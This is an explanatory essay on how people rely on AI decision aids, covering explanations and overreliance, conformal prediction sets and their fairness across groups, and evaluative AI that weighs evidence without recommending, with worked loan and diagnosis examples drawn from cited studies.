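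The mazes also show that making an answer verifiable isn't enough to reduce overreliance. A written path lets someone verify an exit as conclusively as a highlighted one does, but it didn't reduce overreliance. On small mazes, even the highlighted path made no difference. The effect seems to depend on how much easier the explanation makes verification. Fok accepts this, describing verifiability as a spectrum that depends on the user, the task and the display.

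The theory adds to the calculation above, which assumed that checking always finds an error. Suppose the officer can read a feature attribution in one minute, at a cost of 50 cents, but it exposes only one error in ten. Reading it saves 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 = 6 euros on average, well above its cost. But 18 of the model's 20 errors would still go undetected, and if reading the attribution makes her feel that she has checked the file, she may miss some that she would otherwise have caught.

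In lending, an explanation can let the officer check the facts behind a recommendation and catch a mistake like the applicant's outdated debt figure. It can't show whether the applicant will repay, because that depends on the future.

Verification can also be one-sided. A path that goes through a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but another path might still lead to the same exit, so someone who spots the fault still has to solve the maze. Alternatives would help in a variation Fok describes, where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. A path to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would let the person compare them. Nobody had tested this when Fok proposed it, but it suggests that people can check some recommendations only if the system also shows the options it rejected.

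### Too much acceptance, or acceptance in the wrong places

Showing figures for every option does not necessarily have this effect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested 121 people without lending expertise on 12 loan applications each. A model recommended whether to lend and was right on eight of the 12. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw how much weight the model gave to each kind of information, such as income. A third saw the predicted financial outcome of both lending and refusing.

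| Shown with the recommendation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 80% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Feature weights | about 82% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Predicted outcomes of both options | 83.8% | 70.9% | 65.5% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others in their rows.)

This was a pilot study, and none of the differences between the groups is statistically significant. No group did noticeably better than the model's 66.7%. If the predicted outcomes had any effect, they made people accept more wrong advice, especially when the model predicted a loss. That would make sense, because the figures for both options came from the same model as the recommendation and so repeated its mistakes. The feature weights were the same for every application, so they could not have shown anyone which recommendations to reject.

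Acceptance rates like these are a poor measure of how good someone's decisions are. Suppose four of the 12 recommendations are wrong and a participant accepts eight. They get all 12 decisions right if they reject the four wrong recommendations, but only four right if they reject four correct ones instead.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They consider only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, since following the AI changes nothing in the others. They calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible choice between the two answers. They also calculate a "constrained" score for someone who accepts the AI's answer as often as the real person did, but in the best cases for doing so. The gap between the ideal and constrained scores measures the loss from accepting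 advice too often or too rarely, and the gap between the constrained and real scores measures the loss from accepting it in the wrong cases.

The loan officer and her model disagree on 24 of the 100 applications and are each right on half of those, so the best possible total is 92 correct decisions. Suppose she follows the model on 14 of the 24. The best possible total is then 90, so following it slightly too often loses two correct decisions. But if the model is right on only eight of those 14, her total is 82. She has lost another eight by following it on the wrong applications, and a general warning to trust the model less would do little to recover them.

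Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed Bansal's LSAT data. Participants accepted the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of their shortfall from the ideal score came from accepting answers to the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce it. The ideal score in the main analysis is probably too high, because the researchers fitted it to the same data they used it to judge, though they report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

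In their framework, a perfectly rational person who can see the whole question gains nothing from an explanation, because it only repackages information already in the question and the recommendation. Explanations can still help real people by saving them work, which is how the highlighted maze paths seem to have helped.

Guo and Fok also object to calling every accepted error overreliance. Fok imagines two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a lender who accepts both recommendations has relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although the lender had no way to tell them apart. Fok prefers to ask whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person could know at the time. This is fairer to the lender but harder to measure, because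 a researcher has to estimate how likely the AI and the lender each were to be right. Counting accepted errors is still useful for comparing two designs on the same cases, as the maze studies did.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to make recommendations take more effort to accept. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing functions", features meant to make people think before they accept an answer. One asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's, much as ONCOCIN's builders had planned to do with doctors. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted wrong advice less often with the forcing functions, but they also accepted correct advice less often. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

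Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation takes extra effort, but unlike ONCOCIN's requests for a reason, it takes the same effort whether people then agree or disagree. A bank that wanted its officers to think harder could therefore have them record a view on every file before the model's output appears, without making disagreement more work than agreement.

However, a person who has answered first may not read the explanation that follows. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how important each piece of information was, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15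 students.

Spillner and colleagues had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of the people tested this way did not follow it. They first took this to mean that hardly anyone was taking the task seriously, but later decided that they had hidden the instruction too well. It appeared on the easiest case, where everyone tested had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. People who answered quickly were also about as accurate as those who took their time.

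Across all cases, participants spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This could be because reading an explanation takes effort and is more worthwhile after a disagreement. Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right on 11 of the 15 students. If participants' errors were independent of the AI's, the AI would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where they agreed and 41% where they disagreed. But when a person and the AI make the same mistake, the person has little reason to read the explanation that might reveal it.

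When the AI disagreed, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Among people with no previous experience with AI, those shown text explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Experienced people shown text explanations switched only 36.9% of the time when the AI was wrong, but also only 51.1% of the time when it was right. These comparisons are exploratory, and the AI was a simple model that the researchers had deliberately weakened, so a fluent chat assistant might persuade people more or less often. Overall, seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

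## Prediction sets, which offer several answers with a guarantee

Some participants in the LSAT experiments saw arguments for the AI's top two answers, with no assurance that either was right. Any fixed number of options has this problem, since two may be too many for an easy question and too few for a hard one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, adjusts the number of answers to each case. It produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a rate the designer chooses, such as 90%.

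### How the method picks the number of options

Suppose a model looks at photographs of rashes and gives each possible diagnosis a probability. The designers hold back n cases that the model has never seen and whose true diagnosis they know. For each case they compute a score that is higher the worse the model fits the true answer. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a probability of 0.70 gives a score of 0.30. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest, and use as their cutoff the score ranked

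⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

where a is the share of misses they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new patient, the system shows every diagnosis that scores no worse than the cutoff.

With n = 99 and a = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The next patient's results might look like this:

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Score | In the set? |
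|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes |
| Psoriasis | 0.27 | 0.73 | yes |
| Ringworm | 0.16 | 0.84 | yes |
| Scabies | 0.06 | 0.94 | no |
| Lupus | 0.03 | 0.97 | no |

The doctor sees three diagnoses. If the model had given psoriasis a probability of 0.93, she would have seen only that one.

The guarantee comes from counting. The new patient is the 100th case, and if he resembles the other 99, the score of his true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. In general, the set contains the truth at least 1 − a of the time, on average. This requires new cases to come from the same mix as the held-back ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If the clinic buys a different camera or starts treating children, the guarantee no longer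 holds.

The cutoff is the same for every patient, so the length of the list depends on how the model spreads its probability. Only one diagnosis meets the cutoff when the model gives it nearly all the probability, but several do when the probability is more spread out. A long list therefore shows the doctor that the model cannot separate those diagnoses. Lists also get longer if the designers want fewer misses. At 95%, the cutoff would be the 95th smallest score, and if that were 0.95, the list would also include scabies.

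The counting argument does not require a good model. A useless model can meet the guarantee by listing nearly every possible answer, so *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) measures performance by how small the sets are.

The method suits a doctor's list of diagnoses better than the loan officer's list of courses of action, because no course of action is the "true" one. A set could cover whether the applicant will repay, and if it contained both answers, the loan officer would learn that the model can't rule out either. But the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its held-back cases would leave them out and would not resemble new applicants.

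### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% guarantee is an average over patients, so the sets for some kinds of patient may miss the true disease far more often than the sets for others. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* therefore claims more than the method supports when it explains an example 95% set, containing diseases B and D, as a 95% probability that the patient has one of those two.

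Suppose the model learned mostly from photographs of lighter skin. Its prediction sets might contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with lighter skin, who make up four-fifths of the clinic's patients, and for 70% of patients with darker skin. The overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets the guarantee, but the sets omit the true diagnosis six times as often for patients with darker skin.

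The guarantee is also an average over the held-back cases the designers might have drawn. With only nine cases and a = 0.1, the cutoff is the worst of the nine scores. If all nine cases are fairly easy, the cutoff will be too strict for every later patient. The chance that all nine fall among the easiest 80% of cases is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, in which case the sets would contain the truth less than 80% of the time. With 99 cases, the share of sets that contain the truth will usually be within about three percentage points of 90%, and with 999, within about one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may hold back too few cases because the textbook guarantee is valid for any number.

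Even when coverage (the share of sets that contain the truth) is close to its target, it is weak evidence that a set is useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening for retinal disease, found that sets built from one model's raw probabilities almost never contained the truth, and that conformal prediction brought their coverage close to the target. It cautions that this improvement does not establish clinical usefulness.

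A plain set also leaves out how likely each answer is. The doctor with three diagnoses on her screen can't see that the model assigned eczema three times the probability of ringworm, which she would want to know before prescribing a steroid cream. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use such a set is "underdefined", and that it was still unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. The experiments below give partial answers.

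### Sets against lists of three

A simpler way to offer alternatives is a top-k list, which always shows the model's k most probable answers. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether conformal sets, which vary in length, help people more than a top-k list does. They recruited 450 people online for three tasks. One group named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, another chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, and a third classified a name in a sentence, for instance as a politician or a sports team. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. Everyone could choose any label, on or off the list.

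The researchers calibrated the sets to contain the truth about as often as the top-three lists did.

| Task | Possible labels | Average set size | Truth in the set | Truth in the top three | p-value, sets more accurate than lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 0.01 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% | 0.02 |
| Names | 20 | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 0.0008 |

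People were more accurate with sets than with lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, for example, they scored 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists. Sets had no consistent effect on speed.

The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. So a good part of the benefit came from cases in which the system offered no alternatives, and people could take the short list as a sign that they could trust the answer. This makes the result weaker support for offering alternatives than it first appears.

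The experiment also doesn't show that a set beats a single recommendation, because it had no group that received single recommendations. On the emotions, the model's first answer was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people using sets. The model's first answer was also more accurate than they were on the names. People with sets did better than both the model and people working alone only on the objects. Participants couldn't follow the model's first choice because the display didn't identify it.

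People given sets stayed within them about as often as the stated guarantee. In the emotion task, people saw a 92% chance that the answer was in the set, and they chose from it 92% of the time. As with the acceptance rates in the loan experiment, we can't tell from the overall rate whether people left the set when the answer was outside it, so the match may not reflect well-judged trust.

### How many options people can use

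*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included the missing comparison with a single answer, on a task with far more options. Each of 600 people labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels with a search tool. A quarter had no help from the model. The others saw its top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. Overall accuracy was 41% without the model's help, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with a set.

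Although these totals are similar, the results differed greatly between kinds of image. Twelve of each person's 16 images were heavily distorted, for example with blur or artificial snow, and the model had not been trained on such distortion. The researchers also sorted images by how difficult they were for the model. The table gives their accuracy estimates for four kinds of image.

| Images | Average set size | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
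|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, undistorted | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Easy, distorted | about 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, distorted, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy images in the second row, the model's first answer was always right, so further options could only mislead people. On the hard images, its first answer was usually wrong, and people did better with a set. But in the last row, people given a list of 91 labels did about as well as people with no help, who scored 52.2%.

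The distorted images don't meet the condition that new cases resemble the held-back ones. The sets for the hard images still contained the correct answer 90% of the time, but only because the sets had grown so long. Zhang and colleagues report that the figure was nearer 80% on other selections of distorted images.

People sometimes chose the wrong answer even when the right one was on the screen. On undistorted images, when people with ten answers made a mistake, the right label was on their list 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people with sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of working through a long list, which is plausible. However, the single answer and the list of ten came with the model's probabilities, while the sets did not, so the displays differed in more than length.

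The effect of large prediction sets is also hard to separate from the effect of difficult images. On hard, undistorted images, people given sets scored 52.8% when the sets averaged about 51 labels and 74.2% when they averaged eight. But the method gives the largest sets to the images on which the model is most uncertain, and people may find those images harder too.

A much larger experiment dealt with this by showing the same images with sets of different sizes. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 noisy pictures into 16 categories such as "chair" and "bear". Among images of similar difficulty, and counting only sets that contained the truth, people were more accurate with smaller sets unless the image was very easy. Some of this is due to chance, since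 someone who guesses will be right half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten. Long lists may also tire or confuse people, but the result could occur without that.

None of these experiments found a fixed number of options beyond which adding more stops helping. A set of 30 helped people who had little idea what they were looking at, while on the easy images people did slightly worse with even ten options than with one.

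### Letting people's accuracy set the cutoff

If longer lists are more likely to contain the correct answer but harder to choose from, there is no reason to fix the guarantee at 90% in advance. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez instead look for the cutoff at which people make the fewest mistakes. The cutoff is always one of the held-back scores, so 120 held-back images give 120 cutoffs to compare, and testing each once would take 120 answers.

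Their method needs about seven. It assumes that someone who finds the right answer in a set would also have found it in any smaller set that still contained it, and that someone who misses it would also have missed it in a larger set. The system tries the middle cutoff first. If the person is right, the system can infer what would have happened at every stricter cutoff, where the set is smaller and either still contains the right answer or no longer does. If the person is wrong even though the set contained the right answer, the system can infer that they would also have been wrong at every looser cutoff. Each answer settles at least half of the remaining cutoffs, and halving 120 seven times leaves less than one.

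Nobody can test the assumption directly, because a person can see an image for the first time only once. The researchers therefore scrambled the recorded answers to break the link between set size and accuracy. Even when they did this for every image, the cutoff their method selected gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best available.

### Equal coverage and unequal benefit

Designers can correct the rash model's unequal coverage by calculating a separate cutoff for each group from that group's held-back cases. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual without extra assumptions about the data. Many researchers had accepted equal coverage across groups as the standard of fairness for prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether equal coverage produced fair results.

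They recruited another 600 people for three new tasks. Participants identified someone's occupation from a photograph or a short biography, or the emotion in an actor's voice. For each group of people being judged, the researchers calculated how much the sets raised the odds of a right answer compared with no help. They then divided the highest figure by the lowest, so a result of 1 means the sets helped equally with every group.

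| Task and groups | Gap in average set size, one cutoff | Gap in set size, equal coverage | Ratio of benefits, one cutoff | Ratio of benefits, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

In every case, the benefit of prediction sets differed more between groups when the sets had equal coverage, meaning they were equally likely to contain the right answer for each group. With a single cutoff for all groups, sets raised the odds of people answering correctly by 34% for women's voices and 36% for men's. With equal coverage, they raised the odds by 43% for women's voices and 12% for men's. For photographs of older people, sets with equal coverage lowered the odds by 9%, although this could be due to chance.

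The paper's explanation is that raising coverage for a group that is difficult for the model requires longer lists, and people do worse with longer lists. It therefore recommends equalising average set size across groups. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that fairer outcomes were associated with equal set sizes, not equal coverage. This confirmation is limited because the two studies share two authors and the later one used a language model in place of human judges.

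One result from the earlier study doesn't fit the explanation well. The study also tested a method that fixes the average number of options instead of the coverage. On the biographies, this method gave men and women sets of almost the same average size (a gap of 0.01), but the ratio of benefits was 1.34, as unequal as under equal coverage. Equal set sizes may usually help, but they don't guarantee equal benefit, so designers would need to measure people's accuracy for each group.

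### Forcing a choice from the set

The participants in those studies could always choose an answer outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared two versions of a picture task to test the effect of this freedom. In the strict version, people had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, an "Other" button also let them choose from the remaining categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model 84.8%. People were more accurate with the strict version across the whole range of cutoffs that gave good results.

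This is surprising at first, because a person who must choose from a set that lacks the truth is bound to be wrong. But freedom has a cost as well. Suppose that 90 of 100 sets contain the truth, and people restricted to the sets find it in 80 of them. With an "Other" button, they might rescue three of the ten sets that lack the truth, and also leave five sets in which they would otherwise have chosen correctly. Their total would be

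80 + 3 − 5 = 78

As with the loan officer's overrides, the button raises accuracy only if the rescues outnumber the wrong departures.

To explain their result, the researchers compared two counts from the lenient version. There were fewer cases where people answered correctly although the set lacked the right answer than cases where they answered wrongly although the set contained it. This comparison is imperfect because some of the wrong answers would have been choices from within the set, which are also possible in the strict version. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence, and it favours the strict version.

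How far this applies elsewhere depends on how much information people have that the model lacks. Someone looking at a noisy picture of a bear has only the same picture as the model, so their reasons for choosing an answer outside the set are often poor. A doctor may know that the patient has just come back from the tropics, and the loan officer may have the letter showing that the applicant paid off his car. Such facts make it more common for people to be right when they choose an answer outside the set. The picture study didn't include any specialists, and the paper calls for tests with doctors and other experts.

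If the result holds for experts, the requirements for alternatives and contestability conflict. The doctor gets more options than a single recommendation would give her, but she cannot reject them all, even with extra effort or a manager's signature. The record would show that she chose eczema, but not that she believed none of the listed diagnoses was right. The clinic would also be unable to watch for a rise in the use of "Other", which is an early sign that new patients no longer resemble the held-back ones.

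Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients are harmed by the restriction. Some will get a wrong diagnosis because the right one wasn't on the doctor's list, even though the same doctor would have got it right unaided. Researchers call this counterfactual harm. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a way to limit it, in which the person first writes down their own set of answers and an algorithm then combines it with the AI's set. This resembles the plan to have ONCOCIN's doctors enter a treatment first. Because the person's knowledge influences which options appear, a later restriction would do less harm.

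*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) keeps the restriction but adjusts how tight it is. Its system limits the actions a person may take in a game about containing wildfires, and is designed so that the person does at least as well on average as either the person or the AI would alone. This is possible because the restriction can range from a single permitted action, which is equivalent to the AI playing alone, to no restriction at all, and the designers can choose whichever setting works best. The guarantee covers only average performance, and the only human test was on this one simple game.

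Restricting people to the set is riskiest when set sizes are also equalised across groups. Keeping lists short for a group that is harder to classify leaves out the correct answer more often, and the experiments behind the advice to equalise tested it only on people who could choose answers outside the set. In the rash example, the list omits the correct diagnosis for 30% of patients with darker skin. A doctor restricted to the list would misdiagnose all of these patients, while one with an "Other" button might still diagnose some of them correctly.

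## Evaluative AI, which gives evidence for each option and recommends none

A prediction set shows a doctor which diagnoses a model can't rule out, but not why each one is on the list. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* for systems that give those reasons but no recommendation. The doctor picks a hypothesis, such as a disease she suspects, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. Miller calls this evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven decision support.

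### Bluster and Prudence

Miller asks his readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and gives you points for and against it. If you suggest something else, Prudence does the same for that, but never says which option to choose. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

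Miller argues that most explainable AI is built like Bluster. It gives reasons to accept its recommendation, and a contrastive explanation adds reasons to reject the other options. An unconvinced doctor gets no help with the diagnosis she favours. She can accept the recommendation or dismiss it, and either way she may fixate on one possibility. Miller also thinks such systems give her the wrong problem, because she has to judge whether the program's reasoning is sound when she wants to know what is wrong with the patient.

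According to research on expert judgement, experts use intuition to arrive at a few likely explanations, then look for evidence that supports or undermines each. In Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Negative evidence therefore plausibly helps, although people who look for it themselves may use it better than people who are shown it on a screen.

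An evaluative system gives evidence for and against any option, including the one its own model rates highest, whereas a critiquing system comments only where the user's plan differs from its own.

Miller thinks recommendations may still be the better choice when the stakes are low, when time is short, or when an organisation makes decisions at scale. Evaluative AI is for less frequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Lending fits neither description well, because a refusal may matter a great deal to the applicant but the loan officer has forty files to get through.

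### Putting a number on a finding

To build such a system, someone has to calculate how strongly each finding counts for or against each option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used weight of evidence, a measure that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

weight = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The fraction compares how often the finding occurs when h is true with how often it occurs when h is false. A positive weight supports h, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the finding makes no difference.

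Suppose a patient's rash is either ringworm or eczema. The frequencies below are invented, and the logarithms are base 2, so each point of weight doubles the odds.

| Finding | Share of ringworm patients who have it | Share of eczema patients who have it | Ratio | Weight for ringworm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-shaped edge | 80% | 10% | 8 | +3 |
| Itching | 60% | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Rash on both arms | 10% | 40% | 1/4 | −2 |

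The weights for eczema are the same with the signs reversed. The weights for ringworm total 3 + 0 − 2 = +1, so the three findings together double the odds of ringworm.

The total measures how far the findings should move the doctor's opinion, but where she ends up also depends on where she started. If eczema is four times as common as ringworm among her patients, the odds of ringworm start at 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. Eczema is still more likely even though the evidence favours ringworm, and a doctor who saw only the weights could easily conclude that ringworm is more likely. Le and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model on equal numbers of cases for each answer. A clinic can't balance its patients that way, so its display would have to include the starting odds.

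Adding the weights is valid only if the findings are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. Among ringworm patients, and separately among eczema patients, a ring-shaped edge must not make itching more or less likely. If the doctor also records a scaly border, which these patients have exactly when they have a ring-shaped edge, adding its +3 would bring the total to +4 and the probability of ringworm to 80%, although she has learned nothing new. With three or more diagnoses, the condition is harder to meet because "not ringworm" covers several diseases. Two findings that are unrelated within each disease can still be correlated across the group, for instance if both are common in psoriasis and rare in eczema.

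### House prices with and without a recommendation

Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 people online. Each participant judged whether 12 houses, from sales records for Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and the quality of its construction. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction, so they did not know which price the weights referred to. The third group saw no prediction but could look up the weights for all three prices. Participants divided 100 points among the prices according to how likely they thought each was.

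| Shown with the facts | Brier score (lower is better) | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its weights | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same weights, prediction hidden | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.2% | 18.6 minutes |
| Weights for all three prices | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 minutes |

Compared with the recommendation, the weights for all three prices cut overreliance by about 20 percentage points and raised underreliance by about seven. Both differences are statistically significant, but the differences in time are not.

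The paper's claim of better decision accuracy is based on the Brier score, which also depends on confidence. The score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave their answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer given 80% scores 0.04 and a wrong one scores 0.64, so lower is better. The third group scored significantly better than the other two. But someone who gave their first choice 50% every time would score 0.25 whether or not they were right, which is better than every group's average. Some of the third group's advantage may therefore have come from being less confident when wrong rather than from being right more often.

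The cases were hard partly because the researchers had chosen six houses on which the model was right and six on which it was wrong. When a model is wrong half the time, a design that leads people to depart from it more often has many chances to help. If people kept to the rates in the table and found the right price every time they departed from a wrong prediction, the evaluative version would produce more right answers than the recommendation only with a model that was right in fewer than about 76% of cases. The bank's model, at 80%, is above that threshold. People might well treat a better model differently, so this is a rough guide, but the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI would help with a model that is usually right.

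In a second experiment, another 95 people judged the same houses and explained their answers. People who saw the prediction tended to check it against the facts of the house, and one rejected it because the model had not accounted for the house's age. Those who saw weights for a hidden prediction often ignored them, because they would first have had to work out which price the weights supported. People who saw weights for all three prices used them more than either of the other groups on 10 of the 12 houses. They also noticed when the model was uncertain, and one wrote that "Both medium or low could be viable" about a house with similar evidence for each.

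For another house, the weights all supported a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone in the third group chose medium, but the correct answer was high. The model still influenced them even though its prediction was hidden, because anyone who compares the three sets of weights can usually tell which price it predicts.

Miller expects people to value the control that evaluative AI gives them. But in the first experiment, people who saw weights for every price felt no more in control than those who saw a recommendation, and did not like the system any better. Each participant used only one version, whereas Miller's audience had heard Bluster and Prudence described side by side.

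### A tool for skin lesions

Miller illustrates his proposal with a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions. The screen highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

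*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents EvaSKan, a working tool based on this idea. The doctor uploads a magnified photograph and picks one of the seven diagnoses. The program marks features in the image and gives each one a weight for or against that diagnosis. In one version, the features have names, such as "irregular pigmentation". In the other, the program finds its own features, and the doctor has to work out what each one is from five other images in which it is marked.

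On a test set of 140 images, the tool's best version classified lesions about as well as the ordinary image model it is built on, with F1 scores of 80.6 and 80.3. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score out of 100. A model can reach the right diagnosis from an irrelevant feature, such as dense hair around a mole, so these scores don't show that the tool's evidence is accurate too, though the paper treats them as a sign that it is. The paper leaves evaluation by specialists to future work.

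### What clinicians asked to see

Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian development team for 18 months. The team's model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. The developers assumed that clinicians would want a technical account of how the model worked, but when asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed. So the team showed three clinicians the risk score without an explanation and waited for questions. It had permission to show the score only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so they always made their own judgement first.

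The system gave the first infant a risk of 1%. The clinicians agreed and showed little interest. The second infant also scored 1%, but they were slightly worried about this one. One of them, whom the paper calls Hanne, asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?"

The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until all three saw the same signs. This gave the developers the idea of graphing the risk in each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the parts that the model scored highest. With the third infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which they thought was usually a coincidence if there were no other signs.

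The eighth infant scored 76%, although the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" said Hanne. She rewatched the video and did a further movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still found no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as a form of evaluative AI, but it is only a partial one, since the clinicians saw a single risk score and no evidence against it. The graph made the score quicker to check, much as the highlighted paths did in the maze experiments. It shows when the risk rose but not why, so the clenched fist may have had nothing to do with the score. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may assume the model reasons as they do and then trust it too much, or assume they have missed something when its score differs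 from their own judgement.

The study included nine infants and examined trust rather than accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether the eighth infant's score was a useful warning or a false alarm. Two of its authors were also among the people studied, and one may profit if the system is sold.

### Slower decisions and a different threshold

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 290 people in the UK saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. The researchers had prepared the AI's outputs in advance with GPT-4, so participants could not question the model or ask it for more. They set the outputs to be right 70% of the time.

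One group of participants worked alone, and the other four received a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or evidence without a recommendation. All five groups were about equally accurate. Participants given only evidence averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation. Le and colleagues found no such delay, perhaps because their task, dividing 100 points among three prices, takes time in every condition.

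The groups differed in how much evidence people needed before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller measure this threshold as

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A threshold of zero favours neither answer, and a positive one means that the person is reluctant to accept. People working alone had a threshold of about 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. Adding tools for exploration did not undo the effect, since that group's threshold was 0.21 lower. This suggests that the recommendation itself matters, and not just the lack of evidence about other options. With evidence alone, the threshold was 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance.

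Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, which assumes that people started with the right threshold. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 1% of false ones has a threshold of about 1.16. If it fell by 0.34 and they were no better at telling the two apart, they would accept 63% of real themes and 2.4% of false ones. That change is worthwhile in a word puzzle, but it would more than double the false accusations made by a forensic analyst matching suspects to evidence, which is the paper's own example.

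### Objections and replies

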